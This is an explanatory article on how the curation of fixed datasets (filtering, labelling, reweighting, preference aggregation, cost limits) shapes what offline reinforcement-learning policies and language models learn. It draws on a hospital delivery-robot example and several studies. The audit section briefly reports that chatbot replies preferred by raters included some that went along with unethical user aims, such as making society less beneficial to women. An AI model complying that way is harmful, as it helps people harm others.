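# Curating datasets to align offline reinforcement learning with human values

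## How offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by acting, observing what follows, and adjusting to collect more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns a decision rule from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, such as driving logs, treatment histories or a robot's stored runs, without trying out any actions during training.

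The older name for offline reinforcement learning is "batch reinforcement learning". According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022), the field drew little attention until late 2018 and then grew very fast. Its appeal is clearest where trial and error would be too expensive or would hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, uses medicine as an example: no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals already have years of records of what physicians did and how it turned out.

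An offline reinforcement learning system learns only from a fixed set of records, so whoever assembles them has considerable influence over what it does. Dataset curation means choosing, labelling, pruning and extending those records. It is therefore a possible way to align the system, which means getting it to act in line with what people want and value. How well this works depends on how training uses the records and on how it handles situations they don't cover. Most problems arise in those situations.

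### States, actions, rewards and records

A robot that carries medicines and meals around a hospital is, at each moment, in some *state*, which includes its position, its load, the people its sensors detect and how late the delivery is running. It takes an *action*, such as changing speed or direction. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that here is 1 for a timely delivery and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states, actions and outcomes.

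The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real robot cannot see around corners, so its sensor readings don't capture the full state. Prudencio and colleagues note that most offline reinforcement learning researchers know this but treat the readings as full states anyway.

The *return* of a trajectory adds up its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

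return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as a delivery now. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation is taken over the trajectories that the policy itself would produce.

In the offline setting there are no such trajectories, only a dataset of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). Something else, called the *behaviour policy*, produced these records. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020), a set of benchmark datasets for the field, lists human demonstrators, hand-designed controllers and mixtures of several policies among the realistic sources. In the hospital, the source might be porters steering by remote control for the first month and two versions of navigation software after that. Usually nobody can write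 the mixture down as a formula.

### Why unseen actions look good

The simplest way to use the dataset is to copy the recorded behaviour. But the goal is usually to outperform the behaviour policy, which requires acting differently from it. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the robot had gone left. Machine learning works well on questions that resemble its training data, but these questions differ from that data by design. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*, where a system trains on one spread of situations and actions and then meets, or chooses, another.

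Part of the damage comes after deployment. A small steering error can take the robot somewhere the porters never drove it. Its network has no nearby examples for that place, so another error becomes more likely. Levine and colleagues give the standard worst-case bound for a policy that imitates perfectly correct labels. If the policy has an error rate of ε on the kind of states in the records, its expected number of wrong actions over H steps can grow as H²ε. If an expert could also label the states into which the new policy strays, the bound would fall to Hε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 wrong actions against 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

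The more peculiar damage happens during training, before the robot has moved at all. Many methods learn a *value function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Given a correct Q, good behaviour is easy: take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the classic method, fits the function by repeatedly moving each estimate towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

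The reward r and the next state s′ come from the record, but the largest value is chosen from the network's outputs for every action available in s′. Some of those are actions that nobody took there, and for them the network's output is a guess.

Suppose s′ is the approach to a blind corner. The records show porters slowing down there, which is worth 5, and stopping, which is worth 4, but none taking the corner at full speed. Full speed worked well in the records from long empty corridors, so the network extrapolates a value of 8 for it at the corner. The true value is 2, because of the trolleys. The update uses the highest estimate, 8. With γ = 0.9, the state before the corner now gets a target of 7.2 instead of the correct 4.5, and the error spreads to the state before that, and so on back down the corridor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an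 overestimation cascade that gets worse as the gaps in *coverage* (the set of situations and actions that occur in the data) grow.

This can happen even if the network has no bias towards optimism, because taking the maximum of noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose ten unseen actions are each worth 5, and the network independently estimates each at either 3 or 7 with equal probability. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one estimate is 7, and the update uses the largest.

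If a robot learning online overestimates the value of taking a corner at speed, it can try the corner, record the bad outcome, and lower its estimate. A robot learning offline can't collect the data that would correct this error. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that an unseen action can receive an arbitrarily high value because no data contradict it.

This problem also occurs in practice. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which Aviral Kumar and others ran a standard online algorithm on stored data from a simulated running robot. The learned policy's return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, even though it looked like overfitting, the usual failure of a model with too little data.

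Ordinary methods can still do very well if the behaviour policy acted at random, so that every action turns up in the records, because there are then no unseen actions to overrate. Levine and colleagues also cite a robotic grasping system that learned an effective policy from about 500,000 logged attempts with plain Q-learning, although further practice on the real robot improved it considerably. Success depends on how well the data cover the possible actions, and people who gather data from careful professionals should expect it to include few careless ones.

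### Pessimism

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, in which the training rule treats actions missing from the dataset as bad until there is evidence otherwise. Offline training never provides that evidence because it collects no new data.

Some methods limit how far the learned policy can depart from the behaviour policy. Others lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions without constraining the policy. A third group estimates how uncertain each value is, often from how much several networks disagree, and subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty. In 2020, Levine and colleagues judged this last approach weaker in practice because reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get from deep networks.

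The exact form of the cap affects how editing the data changes the learned policy. Levine and colleagues give a toy example, a line of cells with a goal at one end and a behaviour policy that mostly walks the other way. If the cap keeps the learned policy's action probabilities close to the recorded ones, the policy cannot learn the best route, because the records so rarely go towards the goal. It can learn that route if the cap only forbids actions outside the records. Removing some examples of a behaviour therefore changes what the policy learns under the probability-matching cap, but under the looser one, roughly speaking, the behaviour stays available until all its examples are deleted.

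Pessimism has good theory behind it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the main result: with pessimism, the data need to cover only the states and actions that the target policy would reach, and not everything that could possibly happen. The hospital does not need recordings of every bad way to cross the lobby. (A side effect is that coverage starts to act like a goal, since training steers the policy back towards whatever the records contain.)

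A strong penalty on rare actions also undervalues good actions that happen to be rare, and Levine and colleagues suspected that excessive pessimism was among the bigger obstacles to better benchmark results. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call conservatism the field's dominant design principle and argue against it as a default for systems that keep learning after deployment. Such a system may never recover an action to which offline training gave a probability near zero, even if a few trials would have shown that the action was good. They concede that overestimation returns when the penalty is relaxed, though they suggest long-horizon planning as another way to limit it, and they accept that conservative training suits high-stakes deployment. Their argument hardly applies to a robot that works among patients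 with a frozen policy.

### Four ways to train on the records

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to imitate whatever action the dataset records in each state, good or bad. It never estimates the value of an unseen action, so the cascade cannot start, though errors can still compound once the robot is moving. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback, which is that a clone often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, a problem when that policy was mediocre. A clone will also reproduce the porters' bad habits about as often as the porters showed them.

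An obvious improvement is to imitate only the best records. BC-Safe, a baseline in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does this by applying behaviour cloning only to trajectories that keep within a given limit on harm. This approach is easy to explain and audit. However, Prudencio and colleagues observe that when chance affects outcomes, it is hard to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour. For example, if a porter takes a blind corner at speed on a quiet Sunday and hits no one, the record looks excellent.

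Value learning with a penalty keeps the Q-function and builds the pessimism into it. The best-known version, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the usual fitting error:

penalty = α · (average Q over the actions the network currently rates highly − average Q over the recorded actions)

Training reduces the penalty, which lowers high values that the data doesn't support and holds up the values of recorded actions. Levine and colleagues explain that with the first average alone, the learned values provably stay below the true ones but come out much too low. Adding the second average gives better results but weakens the guarantee, which then holds only on average for the current policy. Methods of this family can also *stitch* together parts of different trajectories. If one trajectory shows a good way across the lobby and another a good way into the lift, value learning can join the two,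 even though no single run contains both. The resulting policy may outperform every trajectory in the dataset, but it may also combine parts in an order that nobody recorded or reviewed.

Return-conditioned sequence models, of which the Decision Transformer is the standard example, learn to predict the recorded action from both the situation and the outcome that followed, such as the return over the rest of the trajectory. At the time of use, the operator inputs a high return, and the model produces the kind of action that went with such returns in the data. Poor trajectories are useful as examples of what leads to poor outcomes. But luck distorts the results of this method too, because the model ties an action to whatever happened to follow. Ni and colleagues add that such policies typically stay within the behaviours of the dataset, so asking for a return that no trajectory came near requires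 extrapolation.

### Language models as a case of the same setting

A language model trained on stored responses fits the same description. *CPGD* (2025) describes the two usual ways to define its states and actions. In one, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the other, the state is the prompt, and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. The behaviour policy is the people or other model that wrote the responses.

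In these terms, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes both ordinary training on a large body of text and later fine-tuning on demonstrations (pairs of a prompt and a good answer) as behaviour cloning. If the bad responses are removed first, the model imitates only the best records. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes this as a weighted objective in which each response with a positive reward is weighted in proportion to that reward and every other response has zero weight. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case where all the rewards equal 1. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses labelled with which is better, also fits the token-level version in theory.

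Within a single response, the next state is always the old text plus one more token, so nothing unexpected can appear the way a trolley might from behind a corner in the robot's case. The uncertainty is almost entirely about the reward, which depends on whether the response was any good.

### What a curator can change

A curator can shape a dataset through five operations. *Selecting* determines which behaviour enters the dataset, such as which wards, porters and months it covers. *Labelling* attaches rewards, counts of harm or human judgements to the recorded behaviour. *Filtering* removes records before training. *Reweighting* keeps records but makes some count more than others. *Augmentation* adds records that have been generated, altered or relabelled. Prudencio and colleagues describe one kind, rollouts from a learned model of the environment, which are trajectories that never took place.

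For the imitation methods, several of these reduce to one formula. Training maximises

the sum over all records of w · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and w is the weight of the record. Set every w to 1 and the result is behaviour cloning. Set some to 0 and it is filtering. A common choice for reweighting is w = exp(A/λ), where A, the *advantage*, estimates how much better the action was than the average in that state, and λ sets how sharply the weights differ. The exponential makes this delicate. With λ = 1, an estimate of A that is too high by 3 multiplies the weight of the record by 20. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, warn that a handful of records with large estimated advantages can dominate the whole update. The usual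 fix, a ceiling on the weights, makes all the records that hit the ceiling look equally good.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses these operations to make learning harder on purpose. The team collected more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated control and driving tasks and wrote tools to alter them. One tool thins out the data. Another deletes trajectories within a chosen range of reward and harm, for example the safe and successful ones, to imitate a dataset from reckless or overcautious operators. A third relabels some of the most harmful trajectories as low in harm and raises their recorded reward. A hospital could introduce any of these flaws into its own dataset by accident, through a broken sensor or by using data from an unrepresentative month.

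### Return, cost and the eight trajectories

Liu and colleagues keep harm apart from reward, and there is a good reason to. If a near-collision merely subtracts something from the reward, enough punctual deliveries will pay for it. The alternative gives every trajectory τ two totals, a return R(τ) and a *cost* C(τ), and sets a *cost limit* κ:

maximise the average of R(τ), subject to the average of C(τ) ≤ κ

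In the offline version, Keswani and colleagues also require the policy to stay within a set distance of the behaviour policy, which is another form of pessimism.

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that causes no near-collisions on half its runs and four on the other half exactly meets a limit of 2. Keswani and colleagues therefore use a stricter notion of safety that applies to each state. A state is *feasible* if some policy could satisfy the safety constraint at every step from there on. Their method seeks high return in the states it estimates to be feasible and focuses on reducing the violation in the others.

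The usual safety argument for working offline is that learning such limits by trial and error means breaking them along the way. Another is that people can inspect a fixed dataset before a learned policy controls any machine. They can count the near-collisions, replay the worst runs, check which wards and hours are missing, and remove records. In online learning, a half-trained policy generates the data through its own actions, so a dangerous event has already happened by the time anyone reads the record of it. However, this inspection covers only the records, not the policy that training will produce from them. Levine and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

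Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a plot of total reward against total cost, with one point per trajectory. They describe the trajectories that are high on both as "tempting but risky" for an offline learner.

The hospital's dataset has the same form and contains eight logged trajectories. Return is the number of timely deliveries, cost is the number of near-collisions with people, and the cost limit is 2.

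| Trajectory | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 |

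## Deciding which values the data should express, and whose

Of the hospital's eight trajectories, A has the most on-time deliveries and E has no near-collisions. Someone has to decide how many on-time deliveries to give up to avoid one near-collision, because the trajectories alone don't determine what the robot should learn. That person must then encode the decision in the dataset, and every available way of doing so leaves something out.

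### One log, two objectives

The same log can be used to train policies for more than one reasonable objective. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained policies that choose what help an AI adviser gives to a person making a decision. They first collected a log from 142 people, who each answered 33 questions about which of two exercise plans suited a fictional client. On 24 questions, the system gave no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. The other nine questions tested what people knew without help.

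The team then trained on this log with the reward

r = (1 − λ) · p + λ · d

where p is 1 if the person got the current question right, and d is 1 if the person later got an unaided question on the same concept right. Setting λ to 0 gives a policy for accuracy now, and setting it to 1 gives a policy for learning. The two policies came out differently. The accuracy policy often withheld help when the AI's advice was wrong (the experimenters let it see this, which a real system could not). For people with little taste for effortful thinking, the learning policy favoured explanations without a recommendation.

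In tests on 316 and then 964 new people, the accuracy policy reliably produced more correct answers than a fixed rule of always giving a recommendation and an explanation. The learning policy taught people more than the accuracy policy in only one group, the people in the first test who had little taste for effortful thinking. Changing the objective therefore changed the policy every time, but did not always change the outcome the objective was meant to improve.

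Two features of the log made the exercise possible. The experimenters assigned the kinds of help almost at random, so the coverage was good for either objective. They also included questions that people answered without help. If the log had lacked those questions, relabelling could not have recovered what people learned, just as a hospital that logs only delivery times cannot later decide to train for safety.

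### Five ways to put a value into a dataset

The most direct way to express values in a dataset is to put a reward number on each record, which lets a curator state how much better one outcome is than another. But this forces every consideration onto a single scale, and anything the designer forgets gets a weight of zero. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives the example of a driving reward for reaching the destination, which omits the safety margins that every driver takes for granted.

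A cost with a limit needs a harm that someone can count, and a defensible cap.

In a comparison, a rater chooses the better of two recordings. Comparisons can capture things that nobody knows how to count, such as whether the robot startled a patient, but they carry information only about differences. A rater may prefer trajectory B to trajectory A and think both were too dangerous, but the resulting preference pair records only the preference.

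Approved demonstrations are recordings that the curator endorses as examples to imitate. They contain many details that nobody would think to write down, such as how an experienced porter passes a wheelchair, but they don't show which details mattered. If the porters kept to the left because a lamp on the right was broken, a robot trained on them will still keep to the left after the lamp is fixed.

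The last way to express a value in the data is to leave a behaviour out. A curator can delete every run that takes a blind corner at speed, and pessimism will then steer the policy away from it. But training treats a forbidden action the same way as one that nobody happened to try, so the robot will also avoid a good shortcut that opened last week. Leaving an action out is also a weak prohibition for any system that keeps learning after deployment, because it can try the missing action and find that it is rewarded.

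### A limit and a price

A curator who has both a return R and a cost C can combine them into a single score, R − wC, where w is the penalty for each near-collision. With w = 0.25, trajectory A scores 8.75 and trajectory C scores 7.75. Trajectory A is the best of the eight when w is below 0.5, trajectory C is the best between 0.5 and 2, and trajectory E is the best above 2. Few people have a firm opinion on whether a near-collision is as bad as losing 0.4 or 0.6 of a delivery, but that choice determines whether the top-scoring trajectory has five near-collisions or one.

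With a limit, the curator instead sets how much harm is allowed. Suppose the limit is an average of two near-collisions per run. Always acting as in C gives a return of 8 with one near-collision. A policy that can mix behaviours does best by acting as in A on a quarter of its runs and as in C on the rest, which raises the average return to 8.5 and uses the whole allowance. A quarter of its runs then have five near-collisions, and a hospital that objects to this needs a limit on each run.

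Using a fixed penalty and setting a limit are mathematically close. The standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to penalize the limited quantity and adjust the penalty until the limit holds. Here the penalty settles at 0.5 per near-collision, where A and C both score 7.5. The two approaches respond differently when the data change. Suppose new navigation software adds a trajectory with 14 timely deliveries and 8 near-collisions. With a fixed penalty of 0.75, it scores 8 and beats C's 7.25, so the robot goes from 1 near-collision to 8. Under the limit, the average stays at 2 near-collisions and the penalty rises to about 0.86.

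A weight suits things the hospital is willing to trade off against each other, such as punctuality and battery wear. The λ in Buçinca and colleagues' study is one such weight. If the hospital would not accept more of a harm in return for better deliveries, a limit is more suitable.

A limit also needs a meaningful zero, which a count of near-collisions has but scores learned from comparisons lack. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no comparison, but can change whether the scores clear a given floor. The curator can calibrate the scores against something outside the comparisons, or set the requirement relative to a baseline, such as requiring that patients fare at least as well as they did with the porters. The shift does not affect a relative requirement,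 but such a requirement does not set an absolute floor.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Curators cannot avoid these choices by letting the system work out people's values from what they did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes this approach, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot succeed without extra assumptions, however much behaviour there is to observe.

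A person can be modeled as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observed policy is π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π perfectly, and so would learn nothing from further recordings, cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy no matter what reward function it receives.

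Recordings of a porter slowing down at blind corners fit three different explanations. The porter may want to avoid collisions and plan well, want collisions but be reliably wrong about how to cause them, or want nothing and slow down out of habit. Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as whether all the rewards are doubled, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would resolve most of the others. If the person is irrational, however, watching them in more environments may not help.

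Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, so it doesn't rule out the hypothesis that the porter likes collisions. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The true explanation pairs a planner p with a reward R. Another pairs the opposite reward, −R, with a planner that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then plans as p does. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer.

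Explaining the behaviour as habit does at least as well. Any program for a planner and a reward must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so a program that generates the behaviour directly and adds a blank reward function is close to the shortest possible.

"A few characters longer" depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to encode exactly how strongly each bias affects each decision. They offer this as a conjecture, with plausible but mostly qualitative support, and the sign-flip argument does not depend on it.

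Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, because people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. They call these *normative assumptions*. The most common candidate is noisy rationality, which supposes that people make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. It fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a porter who always underestimates the wait for the lift will seem to enjoy waiting. Other researchers have modelled particular errors, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the goals and the errors together.

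Examining how a person makes decisions might also help identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a poker bet with a strong hand against a very confident Bob. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which goal she has by examining her decision procedure, provided they already knew what its internal variables stood for.

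Datasets of human judgements also rest on a normative assumption. In the standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one trajectory to another depends on the difference in their utilities multiplied by β, a number representing the rater's rationality. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so researchers assume that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to prefer what is better by their own standards. This is easier to believe of someone calmly comparing two short clips than of a porter late for a delivery, which is a good reason to pay for judgements even when recorded behaviour is free. The assumption is less plausible when raters can't properly evaluate what they are judging.

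Developers can use behaviour cloning to train a hospital robot to copy porters without working out what the porters wanted. They do need to work that out if the hospital wants the robot to outperform the porters or work in a new building, because it then matters which of the porters' habits were mistakes.

### When raters disagree

Suppose the raters' judgements are sincere and competent, and they conflict. The hospital shows a large group of people a fast route and a careful route to the same ward. Sixty per cent prefer the fast route and 40 per cent the careful one. If the hospital pools the judgements, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the fast route an advantage equal to the logarithm of the odds:

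ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Even if only a 60 per cent majority prefers going fast, the policy with the highest expected score goes fast on every run, because any positive advantage is enough.

Different kinds of disagreement could also produce the figure of 0.41. Every rater might have been torn and chosen the fast route six times in ten. Or the majority might have barely cared, while the minority used walking frames and were afraid of the robot.

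Training often adds a penalty of strength η for departing from a reference policy. Latham and Moharrami's formula for the best policy implies that training then multiplies the reference policy's odds of going fast by e^(0.41/η). If those odds start out even, the robot goes fast on 60 per cent of runs when η = 1, on 79 per cent when η = 0.3, and on 98 per cent when η = 0.1. The minority's share therefore depends on η, which engineers usually tune for other reasons.

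When raters compare more than two options, adding an option can change which of the others a pooled model prefers. Lin and Brown build on an earlier theorem that, given unlimited data, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks trajectories by their *Borda count*, which depends on how many of the alternatives each one beats, averaged over raters. In the hospital example, adding two slow detours gives four routes. The majority, 60% of raters, ranks them as fast, careful, first detour, second detour. The minority ranks them as careful, first detour, second detour, fast. The fast route now beats 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 other routes on average, and the careful route beats 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The pooled model therefore now favours the careful route, although no rater has changed their mind about fast against careful. A curator who chooses which recordings raters compare is thus influencing which route the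 model favours, perhaps without knowing it.

Lin and Brown also calculate how large a group's share of the data must be to guarantee that its ranking becomes the pooled ranking. Their formula gives more than half for two routes and more than seven eighths for the eight logged trajectories. They tested the effect on simulated robots by letting one group supply ten times as much data as the others. The reward model overrated the trajectories this group liked, but it still scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones because the groups agreed on that point.

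### Extracting what raters agree on

Lin and Brown base their proposal on that last observation. They assume that each rater's reward is the sum of a personal part, which differs between raters, and a shared part, a large penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh any personal gain over a whole trajectory, every rater prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. They aim to transfer this shared part to a new task whose own reward ignores safety.

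Adding the pooled reward to the new task's reward would also bring in the majority's personal goals. Lin and Brown instead combine behaviours. A neural network uses each rater's comparisons to place them in a space of rater types, without needing labels for the types. Training then produces a low-level policy, or *skill*, for each position in that space. A high-level policy learns which skill to use at each moment to earn the most reward on the new task. All the raters dislike unsafe actions, so the skills, and any sequence of them, should be safe.

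They tested this in six simulated control environments, using only stored data for the new tasks. In the averages below, a task reward of 1 equals the reward of a method that was given the true safety signal, and a safety cost of 1 equals the cost of a method that ignored safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
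| Separate safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Pooled comparisons, equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

The skills remove nearly all of the harm while reducing performance modestly, but they don't always beat pooling. In two environments pooling was just as safe and earned more reward, and in a third one version of the new method had a higher harm score than pooling (0.17 against 0.10). The skills' advantage is clearer when the data are lopsided. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the averages for the skills changed by less than 0.02, while those for pooling worsened by at least 0.1. In a small language-model-style test with one query and an 80/20 split between two users, the skills never produced a harmful response, while training on the task reward alone often did.

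In the row for separate safety comparisons, asking raters about safety on its own worked as well as knowing the true signal, so a hospital that has not yet collected its judgements should probably ask raters two questions, one of them about safety alone. The skill method is for people whose existing judgements mix safety with other considerations.

All the raters were simulated and built to share one view of safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, safety got worse. Real disagreement would be harder to handle than random errors. In the hospital, the 40 per cent may prefer the careful route because they think the fast one is dangerous. The disagreement is then about safety itself, so there is no shared view of safety to extract.

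### Keeping the groups separate

Latham and Moharrami preserve the disagreement by giving each source of preferences its own reward model. The policy maximises the average score from one source, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, while keeping the average score from the other source above a floor. In the hospital, the policy could serve staff waiting for medicines while guaranteeing a minimum average score for patients who are unsteady on their feet. The method gives the second score a weight, as described above, and raises it until the score meets the floor.

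The paper is mainly theoretical and bounds how far the policy can fall below the floor when both reward models are learned from limited data. As the number of comparisons N grows, the performance loss caused by errors in the main group's scores shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the loss caused by errors in the protected group's scores shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving the second loss takes about four times as many comparisons. This matters for labelling budgets because a protected group is usually a minority, and ordinary sampling would collect fewer judgements for it than for the main group, although the method needs more.

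Latham and Moharrami tried the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 74,000 training comparisons that record separately which response is safer and which is more helpful. The policy chose between two stored responses to each prompt, maximising safety while keeping helpfulness at or above a floor. The floor was 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness score to the best achievable one. On the training data, the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, and the helpfulness score rose from −0.89 to −0.65, almost exactly the floor. The policy also met the floor on the test data.

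This shows that the optimisation works, but it shows little about anyone's welfare. The scores come from the same learned reward models that the policy was maximising, and helpfulness and safety are two criteria, not two groups of people. The guarantee also holds only on average over all prompts, so good treatment in some situations can offset bad treatment in others. Someone still has to choose the floor, but a hospital's patients could at least debate that choice, which they could not do with a pooled advantage of 0.41.

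### Auditing the values in an existing dataset

Many developers inherit their feedback data and have no say in who the raters were or what they saw. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to audit such data. They searched philosophy and technology-studies journals for work on human values, narrowed 2,361 articles to 120, and grouped the values they found there into seven categories. Five annotators then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from a dataset, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. In a trial on 200 conversations, the annotators agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

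| Category | Share of the 6,501 |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The team used these labels to train a classifier that was about 80 per cent accurate, then ran it on the whole Anthropic dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca. Wisdom and knowledge were the most common values in all three datasets, making up 78 per cent of WebGPT and 67 per cent of Alpaca. Justice and rights were the least common, with 1.8 per cent of the Anthropic data and less than 0.2 per cent of the others.

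Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets under-represent prosocial and civic values, but their figures support a narrower claim. In the Anthropic data, wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.8 per cent of the replies that raters chose and 33.7 per cent of those they rejected. Justice and rights accounts for 1.76 per cent of each. A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected replies, and on this measure they barely differ. The categories seem to track what the conversation was about. For example, one exchange counts under justice and rights because the user asks how to buy a slave, although the reply only asks whether the user is sure.

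The audit still helps show how well the data covers each value, which matters because a model that has seen very few conversations about rights has had little chance to learn how people want it to handle them. The authors also warn that their taxonomy is mostly Western, that a different taxonomy would give different results, and that a conversation often involves several values but the method allows only one.

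While reading the replies that raters had marked as better, the annotators found several with unethical content, including one that went along with a user who wanted to make society less beneficial to women. This was the most usable finding, more so than the percentages, because a curator can immediately correct or remove those records.

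## Finding out what the recorded behaviour already teaches

Pessimism steers a policy back towards the behaviour in its dataset, so the choice of records shapes the policy even when the reward labels are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on rewards that were all zero, random, or the exact opposite of the true ones, and many of the robots still performed well. A curator who knows what a policy learns from a dataset without its reward labels can tell how much the labels need to change the policy's behaviour, and whether the records will make that change easier or harder.

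### Why coverage acts as an unstated goal

Suppose the hospital's labelling software breaks and gives every record a reward of 0. The records show the robot taking two routes. It always completed its 20-step run along the main corridor. On the kitchen corridor, trolleys kept getting in the way, so a supervisor pressed the stop button around the sixth step, which ended the recording.

The labels don't favour either route. But a pessimistic method must also assign a value to the place where the kitchen recordings end. Nobody recorded an action from there, so the method assigns the lowest value it can, say −20. Value learning propagates this value back along the route until the whole kitchen corridor is valued at −20. The main corridor stays at 0, so the policy takes it.

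Negating the true rewards doesn't change the choice. If a run along the main corridor makes 8 deliveries and a run along the kitchen corridor makes 2 before the stop, the main corridor is worth −8. The kitchen corridor is worth −2 − 20 = −22, where 20 is the penalty for leaving the data. The kitchen corridor would score higher only if that penalty were smaller than 6.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem

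maximise the labelled return, subject to never leaving the data

even though nobody wrote the constraint down. The proof starts from the fact that a pessimistic method must do well under every reward function that matches the labels on the recorded actions, however low that function goes elsewhere. One such function is the labels minus a large fine for each step outside the data. Training therefore gives much the same result as if someone had added the fine. The proof covers nine published methods. The paper's name for the effect is a "survival instinct", although it is only arithmetic.

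The constraint applies to the whole run. Every action in the kitchen corridor before the stop is in the data, so a behaviour clone may well follow that route. A pessimistic policy avoids the route because it leads to where the data end. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with online learning, where methods usually favour uncertain actions and so push the system beyond the data it already has.

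### When wrong labels do little harm

If every policy that stays within the data is good by the hospital's real standards, it hardly matters which of them the labels favour. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. To measure it, they consider all the policies that come close to solving the constrained problem under any reward labels from a given set. If the worst of these policies falls short of the best achievable true return by ε, the bias is 1/ε, or infinite when ε is zero.

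Informally, their theorem says that a policy trained on any labels from that set loses at most about ε of true return and rarely leaves the data. It assumes that

- the data include everything the optimal policy would do;
- the labels are bounded, and brief excursions outside the data can't earn much extra labelled reward;
- the method is pessimistic enough and the dataset large enough.

The theorem also doesn't account for how hard it is to find such a policy in practice. Li and colleagues sum up the result by calling offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust", meaning that it can work if either the labels are correct or the data have a positive bias.

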